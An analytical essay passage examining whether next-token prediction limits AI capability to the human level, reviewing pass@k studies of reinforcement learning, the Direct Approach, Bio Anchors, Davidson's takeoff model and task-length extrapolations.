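OpenAI's September claim is harder to assess. OpenAI says that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time, and it gives a construction. Whether this can happen is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Until specialists have examined the result, it is best treated as a claim.

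On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warned that those without formal proofs could contain errors. Many have proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

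A correct answer may also have been published already. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. Finding the papers was useful, but other people had already solved the problems. This kind of error is less likely with a famous conjecture, because many specialists would know if somebody had settled it.

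If even one of the new results holds up, a system built on a language model has gone beyond the combined knowledge of everyone who wrote its training text, which refutes the claim that such systems can only reproduce human knowledge. But the systems behind these results were also trained with reinforcement learning and could reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides some of the feedback that Sutton says imitation lacks. People may also have chosen promising problems or discarded failed attempts, and Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting his problem. The results therefore don't show that prediction alone could have produced them.

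### Whether the base model could already do it

Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by giving base models many attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts looks incapable if you test it once, but with 1,024 attempts it has a 64% chance of solving the problem.

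In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve.

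One objection is that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the correct answers. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) required the reasoning to be correct as well, and the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it could make mistakes.

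Other researchers suggested that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning system, so it wasn't a base model. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but it doesn't measure what the model had learned from predicting human text.

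*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that base models can perform better than ordinary sampling suggests. Its method favors whole answers to which the model assigns high probability, whereas lowering the temperature favors likely tokens one at a time. Suppose one answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while six answers begin with B and have a probability of 10% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 starts with A only 31% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Sampling in proportion to the squared probabilities of whole answers picks the answer that begins with A 73% of the time. With this method and no further training, base models scored close to versions trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes higher.

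These experiments suggest that on problems of ordinary difficulty, a base model already has much of the ability that reinforcement learning appears to add. This finding may not extend to the mathematics of 2026, because the models were far smaller than the leading systems and the problems had known answers. Developers have also increased the amount of reinforcement learning since then, so it has more opportunity to build new abilities out of old ones.

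Asking whether the base model "already" had an ability is also problematic, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including a proof of any theorem that has one. Even a program that picked each token at random from 50,000 options would have about one chance in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of writing a particular 1,000-token proof, and nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Someone who says that a base model could have made a discovery should specify how many attempts it would need. If it would need a thousand, prediction training supplied most of the ability and reinforcement learning reduced the number of attempts. A discovery that would take 10³⁰ attempts was out of reach in practice until reinforcement learning.

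Developers could run this test on a result like the Jacobian counterexample by giving the base model the same problem and a program that checks each proposed function, then counting the attempts until one passes. They would also need to repeat the test with partly trained versions of the model to see when the number of attempts falls sharply. Outsiders can't do this with the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts because OpenAI hasn't released it.

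## What the Direct Approach forecast assumes

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) try to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Any forecast based on training computation needs an assumption about what a model gains from predicting text better, and they base theirs directly on the loss. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing an expert can't tell from a human expert's. They assume that such a model would be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Their main example of a transformative task is scientific research, which they represent by the writing of scientific papers.

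The forecast therefore needs imitation to get as far as the human level. Whether imitation can go any further makes no difference to it.

### A judge who reads one token at a time

Barnett and Besiroglu interpret the reducible loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human text and the model's predictions. This divergence determines how quickly someone could tell the two apart. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a human writer and the model each are to produce any given token. The judge receives a text from one of them and starts at even odds. If the first token is twice as likely to come from a human, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a human. If the second is six times as likely to come from the model, they become 3 to 1 in favour of the model. The judge stops at 9 to 1 either way, which is 90% confidence. Statisticians call this procedure a sequential probability ratio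 test.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Single tokens push the total up or down, but on average each one moves it towards the truth by d nats, where d is the divergence per token. The judge stops when the total reaches ln 9, about 2.20, in either direction. Since 90% of the verdicts are right and 10% are wrong, the total moves 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats in the right direction on average. Dividing this by the average step gives the expected number of tokens:

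tokens ≈ 1.76 / d

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge needs about 176 tokens, the length of a longish paragraph. Halving the divergence doubles this to about 352. At Chinchilla's refitted reducible loss of 0.16 nats, 11 tokens are enough.

The calculation treats language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means its statistics stay the same and one long sample is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approximation reasonable but wondered whether it would fail for texts containing new scientific discoveries. It could also fail for long outputs if a model's early mistakes lead to more mistakes, because the later text would then be easier to recognise as machine-written.

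### Slowing the judge down

No real judge knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of tokens a given judge needs to tell its output reliably from a human expert's. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a chess program. Few games last that long, so the program can pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game. Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore expect it to play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

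They get from the ideal judge to a human one by multiplying by a slowdown factor:

k-performance ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / d

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a judge 53 times slower than the ideal one needs about 9,300 tokens. Halving the divergence doubles that to about 18,600.

Barnett and Besiroglu describe the slowdown in two ways, which they treat as nearly equivalent. In one, the judge notices only one piece of evidence in 53 but gives it the right weight. In the other, the judge notices everything but shifts the log odds only 1/53 as far as it should. The figure of 9,300 tokens applies to the first judge. The second would read about 11,600 tokens, and by then the evidence would be so strong that the judge would almost never be wrong, despite claiming to be only 90% sure. Sempere objected that people this cautious could notice their caution and update faster. He suspected that real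 judges also mistake some signs of a machine for signs of a person.

Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of staff at Epoch. The resulting distribution has a median of about 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 289. They also proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and for being right 90% of the time. Comparing the volunteers with the ideal judge would measure the slowdown and test the method's assumption that it is the same for different kinds of text. In a later version of the forecast, Epoch AI still called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input because reliable data were lacking.

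In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) doubted the experiment would work as described, because nobody knows how likely people are to write a phrase that doesn't occur in any collection of text. Liu suggested having people distinguish between two language models instead, since their probabilities are known.

Liu also made a rough estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, so they gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the scaling law, an ideal judge should gain about 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4. Dividing this by the players' rate gives a slowdown between 5 and 14. This is weak evidence, because the game used several AI systems and players could ask questions. But it is the only estimate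 here based on how people performed, and it is far below 53.

### From length to computation

The forecast also depends on how long a model must escape detection. Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates run from about 3,100 tokens at the 15th percentile to about 142,000 at the 85th, which puts the median near 21,000. Epoch AI says it anchored this input to the length of a typical scientific paper, which it puts at 5,600 tokens, so the median is nearly four times that length. To escape detection for 21,000 tokens by a judge 53 times slower than the ideal one, a model needs a divergence of about 0.0044 nats per token, roughly 1/36 of Chinchilla's.

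The scaling law converts this into a number of operations, C. The formula, based on the original Chinchilla constants, is the one behind the earlier comparison of cheap and leading models:

d = 1070 / C^0.155

With such a small exponent, doubling the length for which a model can pass takes about 90 times as much computation. Combining the formulas gives these requirements, in operations:

| Length to pass for | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
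|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 10³⁴ | 10²⁹ | 10²⁵ |
| 21,000 tokens | 10³⁹ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 142,000 tokens | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁵ |

Within each row of the table, the model needs less computation when the judge is worse. Replacing the median slowdown of 53 with 10, which is within Liu's range, raises the requirement more than ten-thousandfold. The lowest figure in the table is about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, so the method implies some probability that transformative AI has already arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore adjust the distribution to account for the fact that it hasn't.

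Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents its method as an alternative to the brain-based forecast Bio Anchors. Readers can choose the slowdown by looking at an existing model. Someone who thinks Chinchilla reasons coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. This kind of reasoning led Barnett to a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰. He also wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

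Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a 4,000-word paper, Liu concluded that a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's computation, which would cost some 200 years of global GDP at the price Liu assumed. Liu took this as near-proof that the first AI to match human scientists won't be a scaled-up GPT. Barnett and Besiroglu could accept that conclusion, because their estimate is an upper bound on the computation transformative AI would require, not a claim that anyone will build it by imitation.

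### Whether passing for an expert shows competence

Barnett and Besiroglu call their central assumption "indistinguishability implies competence". A judge could recognise a model's papers by any flaws that experts' papers lack, so if no judge can tell them apart, the model's papers have no such flaws. When the divergence is zero and the judge is ideal, the assumption is hard to fault as a claim about the text. The model's proofs would be valid exactly as often as the experts'.

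It is less convincing as a claim about research. Suppose a model writes a paper like the chemist's, which reports the yield of a new reaction. The model hasn't run the reaction, so it has to make up a number. If the number is in the right range, a judge would have to repeat the experiment to find out it was invented. Barnett argues that papers which are good and not fraudulent presumably come from a process that carries out all the steps of research. But the text alone may not show whether a paper is fraudulent. When a commenter pointed out that most science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, and that such models might not transform science immediately.

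The forecast also relies on a weaker version of the assumption, in which the judge is human and the divergence is above zero. In the worked case, the human judge reads 9,300 tokens at 0.01 nats each, for a total of 93 nats of evidence. An ideal judge with that much evidence would put the odds at about 10⁴⁰ to 1 against the model. The human judge misses nearly all of it, and the forecast assumes that nothing they miss affects the quality of the work.

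Much of the difference between the model and the expert probably doesn't matter, such as a slight preference for certain words. But 93 nats could also come from 31 steps of an argument at which the expert always makes the right move and the model makes it only one time in 20, since each such step adds ln 20, or about 3 nats. A paper with that many failed steps would be worthless. A judge who couldn't check the steps might let it pass, but one who could would reject it early on, so a slowdown of 53 would be wrong for that judge.

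Barnett and Besiroglu allow for an arbitrarily strong judge, with special tools or unlimited time. A stronger judge makes it safer to infer competence from passing the test, but it also has a smaller slowdown, and the table shows how quickly the required computation rises as the slowdown shrinks. A forecast that relies on a strong judge's rigour therefore can't assume only the computation needed to fool a weak one.

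Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the model's average score and people's without needing a judge, but the limit is only useful when the total divergence (length times divergence per token) is small. For 93 nats, the limit is about 6.8, which rules out nothing because scores run from 0 to 1. Even for the 1.76 nats at which the ideal judge stops, it is 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. To guarantee an average score within 0.1 of the human average over 21,000 tokens, the divergence would have to be below a millionth of a nat per token. If the scaling law held that far, this would take about 10⁵⁸ operations. A model could be competent long before it met this guarantee, but the forecast has to assume that it would be.

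### Competent systems that don't pass

Barnett and Besiroglu explicitly deny the converse of their assumption, since a program can be excellent at Go and still play in a way that is easy to tell from a person's. They call their result a soft upper bound because developers may find a more efficient way to automate a task than imitating the people who do it. The human level appears in the forecast because they chose it as the target, so anyone who cites the forecast as evidence that next-token prediction caps capability at the human level has misread it.

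Systems released since then suggest that the bound is loose. With a slowdown of 53, the formula predicts that GPT-4's base model would pass for a human expert for about 700 tokens, and that a model trained with a hundred times as much computation would do so for about 1,500. Yet the early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed METR's 16-hour tasks about half the time. Reinforcement learning contributed to that result, so it doesn't test the formula's accuracy for pure prediction, but it does show that developers can reach this level of capability without near-perfect imitation.

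Sempere describes the Direct Approach's result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because it holds only if the scaling law continues and the other approximations don't introduce too much error. If a model that imitates human text with a small divergence still lacks some necessary ability, the computation required could exceed the estimated bound, or no amount might be enough.

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing its upper bounds with the computation people needed to master these games. A bound far above the actual figure would show that the method is uninformative. It would be more damaging to find a model that judges can't tell from an expert over a whole game, but that regularly loses to the experts it imitates.

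### Human text and model text

The training loss measures how well a model predicts human text, which involves the divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. The judge in the forecast has to recognise text that the model wrote, which involves KL(q‖p). Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation contains both divergences, but the scaling law gives only the first. Liu distinguishes the two, then treats them as equal for a model that is close enough to human text.

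Divergence measured on human text can be a poor guide to how quickly a judge would recognize a model's own writing, if the differences are rare but obvious. Suppose a model writes exactly like people, except that one token in a thousand is something no person would write. On human text, it gives these absurd tokens a thousandth of its probability, so its divergence is 0.001 nats per token. By the formula, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 93,000 tokens. But the first absurd token would appear after about a thousand tokens, and the judge would spot it immediately. Sempere raised a similar worry about rare but clear tells, such as the misshapen hands in AI-generated pictures. If a model has such tells, the forecast underestimates the computation needed to pass as human, unless developers find a separate way to remove them.

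Missing insights have the opposite effect. Suppose experts write a brilliant step once in a thousand tokens, and the model would do so only once in a million. This adds about 0.006 nats per token to the model's loss on the experts' text, because the model gives these steps such low probability. A judge reading the model's text sees only that the steps are absent, which provides about 0.001 nats of evidence per token. So the model can pass as an expert for about six times as long as its loss suggests, even though it lacks the ability that makes the experts valuable.

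### If the floor isn't the entropy of text

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that E may reflect the architecture and training method, not the text. Barnett replied that a rich enough family of models would remove the problem, but conceded that current models probably aren't rich enough, for instance because they can process only limited context.

This matters more for the forecast than his reply suggests. If the fitted E is 0.01 nats above the true entropy, a model whose loss falls to E still differs from human text by 0.01 nats per token. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would recognise that model after about 9,300 tokens on average, however large it was. That is less than half the median requirement of 21,000, so scaling this kind of model could never meet it. The refitted E has a standard error of 0.03, three times this hypothetical gap, and that standard error doesn't cover the possibility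 that part of E is due to the architecture.

The forecast dates also depend on the Chinchilla constants. In *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), Convergence Analysis ran a notebook version of the model with the original constants and then with the refit by Besiroglu and his colleagues. With the refit, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. The refit used the same data but changed both the estimated divergence of existing models and the rate at which it falls.

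The commenter who questioned E also asked why a scaling law for web text should apply to scientific papers, and argued that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones. Barnett accepted the first point and said he would use a law fitted to scientific text if he had one. He responded to the second by saying he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems. But a new poem doesn't have to be true, so this is weak evidence about new science. A paper may also take more thought than its length suggests. Another commenter noted that an equation can describe reality in a single line, but finding it may have required keeping many more things in mind.

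### Later versions and the authors' views

Epoch AI's model turns the requirement into a date. It projects spending on the largest training runs, multiplies it by the number of operations a dollar buys, and adjusts for gains from better algorithms. It repeats this projection many times with different inputs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of projections in which available computation exceeds the requirement by that year.

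Because the method produces an upper bound, Epoch AI added a correction in July 2023 that moves the requirements closer to 10²⁵ operations. It multiplies the distance by five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI judged that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models of this kind remain the dominant approach.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reran the 2023 version with inputs from a forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and its experts expected much slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms than Epoch AI did:

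| Inputs | Median date | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2036 | 70% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% |
| Epoch AI, latest version | 2029 | 85% |

The difference in spending growth had the largest effect. Epoch AI had assumed 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range to between 146% and 246%, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. The estimates of the slowdown and the required length stayed essentially the same, so the move from 2036 to 2029 doesn't reflect new evidence about imitation.

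Convergence Analysis tested how much those two estimates matter, using a version of the model with a median of 2033. Setting the slowdown between 2 and 5 moved the median to 2076, and requiring ten times the length moved it to 2057. Changes in the other direction made little difference, because the model is already adjusted for the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived.

Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls in March 2024 and lists no later updates. Epoch AI says the results illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and are not its authors' overall view. Later in 2023, Barnett's own estimate was about 10³² operations with that year's algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within about 15 years if nothing delayed it. Allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong,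 he put his median at 20 to 30 years.

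## What other compute-based forecasts assume

Barnett and Besiroglu say openly that their estimate measures how hard it is to copy people. Many other forecasts based on computing power say little about imitation, so a reader has to work out what they assume by asking:

- Does the forecast need text prediction to reach the human level?
- Does it let ability keep rising beyond that level as computing power grows?
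- What happens to its dates if an imitation ceiling holds?

What a compute-based forecast assumes about a human-level ceiling depends on whether it predicts arrival or takeoff. An arrival forecast gives a date for AI that reaches some level of ability, usually close to the human one. A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes that level, so a ceiling there would undermine it more.

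### Bio Anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her report is usually known as Bio Anchors. She assumes that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. For a neural network of that size, her formula is:

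training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better.

The horizon is very short in next-token prediction because the model gets feedback on every token. It is longer for a skill such as learning an unfamiliar video game, which takes a person hours. Cotra works through that case with a horizon of one hour and a network of about 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the network needs about 65 billion examples, each an hour long, and about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If feedback came every second, the network would need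 1/3,600 as many operations.

Cotra considers every horizon from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model. She therefore divides her probability between three ranges of horizon and three other biological comparisons:

| Hypothesis | What it is based on | Median operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
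| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

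The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low.

### What Cotra says about imitation

Bio Anchors describes imitation as one way to shorten the horizon. Developers could train a model on behaviour that is "hard to distinguish from behavior transcripts generated by human experts", which is almost the standard the Direct Approach later adopted. The model would then get feedback at every step, and the experts' behaviour would already reflect what works in the long run.

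But Cotra lists several alternatives. People could rate a model's actions as it works. Copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years, without any human examples. Developers could also train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, string many steps together, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. Each step might be no better than a person's, but a long enough chain could reach conclusions that no person would. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, argues more generally in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build transformative AI.

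Cotra also gives a reason to doubt that text prediction would be enough. She thinks a single transformative model would have to "learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human", whether it replaced workers in many jobs or sped up research. To her, both seem to require learning in "novel domains which would not have been represented fully in the training dataset". She notes that GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in nearly all language-based jobs. This 2020 comparison is badly out of date, but the requirement doesn't depend on it.

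Her formula counts training examples regardless of where they come from, and she sets aside the possibility that data run out. With the constants above, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (her central estimate) needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example is one second of reading, or about three tokens, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 130 times what Llama 3 trained on. Human writing alone probably couldn't supply that much for pure imitation, so even the neural-network estimates that call for less compute seem to require another source of data.

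### How much a ceiling would move the dates

Cotra describes a disagreement about how much of a model's training must have a long horizon. On one view, "generative training will cause the model to build up useful concepts and representations", and only a little fine-tuning is needed afterward. Several researchers told her they found it plausible that learning to predict what happens next would account for most of the training computation. On another view, a substantial share of the training examples must be long for a model to learn skills such as mastering a new subject over months.

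If 1% of the training examples last a subjective year and the rest last one second, the average horizon is about 3.7 days. Training then takes over 300,000 times as much compute as it would with one-second examples alone. Cotra initially leaned toward the second view but ended up very uncertain.

A ceiling at the level of a competent person would not change her dates, because she requires only that AI learn about as well as a human. AI workers could still transform the economy by working faster and in greater numbers. A lower ceiling would make the imitation route fail. Suppose it ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis completely, which is the extreme case, since that hypothesis also covers reinforcement learning with quick rewards. If its 20% were divided among the other possibilities in proportion to their own probabilities, the total for the two hypotheses that require the least compute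 would fall from 25% to about 6%. This would remove many of the early dates, but the median would not move very far because it would still fall within the medium-horizon hypothesis.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives the dates as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. His later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis finding that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a takeoff model on her framework, underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Correcting that makes the dates earlier, whether or not imitation has a ceiling.

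### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) assumes that effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so making the algorithms twice as efficient counts the same as doubling the computation. The report weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and counts AI as "readily" able to perform a task if an organisation could profitably use AI for it within a year.

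Davidson's best guess, according to the summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is that performing 100% of tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as performing 20%. The model's median time between these milestones is only three years because of feedback loops, which Davidson describes in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up hardware progress, which leads to better AI.

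Neither the slides nor the report's definitions require training on human text. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post about the report, assumes that "AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute" and better algorithms. Davidson's model therefore requires a training method that keeps working from 20% to 100% automation. If imitation were the only method and could not exceed the average author's ability, the automated share would stall well before 100%. A ceiling at the level of the best practitioner of each task would still allow full automation, because the list contains only tasks that people were already paid to do.

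Davidson describes progress beyond this point by the number of AIs. He takes the year when the world can run 10 billion AGIs (systems that can do nearly all cognitive tasks) as the point where AIs' abilities "significantly exceed the collective cognitive abilities of humans". A commenter on Davidson's post noted that, with the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about 10¹³ times as much computation as running one for a human work year. The computation used to train one would therefore be enough to run 10 billion of them for 1,000 work years each, even if no single AI were smarter than a person.

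Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* also reports that Davidson expects significantly superhuman AIs within a year of full automation. This prediction conflicts most directly with a human-level ceiling. Even under such a ceiling, a large population of human-level AIs could make discoveries by running experiments, as human researchers do, and training on the results could then take them past it. Physical limits would also slow them. Davidson calculates that, with equipment and technology fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold.

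### Forecasts that extrapolate task length or revenue

Some forecasts from 2025 and 2026 extend a trend in what AI systems do, such as the growing length of the tasks they complete in METR's tests, without using loss or training computation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, April 2026) puts the doubling time for task length at 4 to 4.5 months.

At that rate, going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a 2,000-hour work year requires about seven doublings, or 28 to 31 months. Another five or so doublings lead to 80,000-hour tasks, about the length of a whole career. No single person could finish a longer task, so a forecaster who extends the trend further assumes that AI will exceed the range of individual human ability. Long before that point, the forecaster assumes that the trend doesn't change when AI reaches the level of a skilled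 professional.

Extrapolating revenue involves a similar assumption. A forecaster who extends AI companies' revenue until it rivals the world's total wages is assuming that AI can do most paid work, or can sell something that people can't provide. Neither kind of extrapolation includes a variable for imitation, so an imitation ceiling could appear in the data only as an unexplained slowdown. It might not appear at all, because the systems behind these trends were also trained with reinforcement learning.

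### GPT-5 and pretraining compute

Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Epoch thinks OpenAI got better returns from focusing on the training that follows the prediction stage, using a smaller model.

This is a problem for any forecast that uses the computation spent on text prediction as a stand-in for ability. A smaller prediction run should give a higher loss, according to the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, and therefore text that is easier to tell from a human's. Even if the law is right about the loss, ranking the two models by loss could still put them in the wrong order for most practical purposes.

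Davidson's framework can accommodate the finding by counting the better training method as an improvement in algorithms, which gives GPT-5 more effective compute from less actual compute. But if forecasters infer a model's effective compute from its capability, no result could disprove the claim that effective compute determines capability. To test the claim, they would have to estimate the quality of the algorithms before seeing the model's test results.

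In the Bio Anchors framework, GPT-5 is modest evidence for the view that training on prediction gives a model most of what it needs and that longer-horizon skills take little extra compute to add. The tasks used to train those skills are still far shorter than the subjective months that concerned Cotra. GPT-5 also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because a larger model trained the same way might have done better.

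### The assumptions side by side

The table assumes a ceiling at the level of a competent expert. Entries marked "stated" are what the forecasters say themselves, and entries marked "inferred" follow from how their forecasts work.

| Forecast | Needs text prediction to reach the human level? | Lets ability rise beyond it? | Effect of the ceiling on its dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Stated: the estimate is based on imitation, but another method may get there sooner | Stated: a model that passes for an expert may be better than one. Inferred: the forecast doesn't need this | Inferred: none |
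| Bio Anchors | Stated: no, imitation is one option among several | Inferred: possible, but the forecast needs only human-like learning | Inferred: little or none |
| Davidson's model | Inferred: no, any method will do if more effective compute keeps automating more tasks | Stated: yes, AI surpasses the human level, and the number of AIs grows | Inferred: little change up to full automation, slower progress afterwards |
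| Trends in task length | Inferred: no | Inferred: yes, if the line continues past what one person can do | Inferred: none while reinforcement learning sustains the trend |

If next-token prediction capped capability below the expert level, the Direct Approach would be affected most, because its estimate would no longer be an upper bound. Some of the early dates in Bio Anchors would no longer hold, and the share of tasks automated in Davidson's model could stay below 100% unless developers had another way to train.

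### A ceiling that changes the takeoff but not the arrival

Suppose AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2033. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold over those three years, it grows about 21-fold per year. Suppose also that there is enough computing power in January 2033 to run 100 million AGIs, and that this number grows at the same rate. It would then grow a hundredfold, to 10 billion, in about 18 months.

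Without a ceiling, the AIs would keep getting better at research after January 2033. If this doubled the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold increase would take nine months. With a ceiling at the human level, and no other training method to get past it, the rate stays as it was:

| Milestone | No ceiling | Ceiling at the human level |
|---|---|---|
| AI can perform 20% of tasks | January 2030 | January 2030 |
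| AI can perform 100% of tasks | January 2033 | January 2033 |
| 10 billion AGIs | October 2033 | July 2034 |
| Individual AIs far better than any person | Within a year of full automation | Not reached |

An arrival forecast that counts full automation as success gives January 2033 with or without the ceiling. A takeoff forecast changes a great deal, because under the ceiling the world has twice as long to adjust between full automation and 10 billion AGIs, and it never faces a single system that far outthinks its experts.

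The result depends on where the ceiling is. If it left 10% of research work to people, that work would take as long as before, and research could go at most ten times as fast however many AIs did the rest. Full automation would then never arrive, though a forecast that required only 90% automation could still be right. Forecasters could test for such a ceiling by tracking systems trained mainly by imitation as effective compute grows. If the ceiling exists, these systems' scores should level off near those of the best human practitioners, even on tests that leave room for higher scores.
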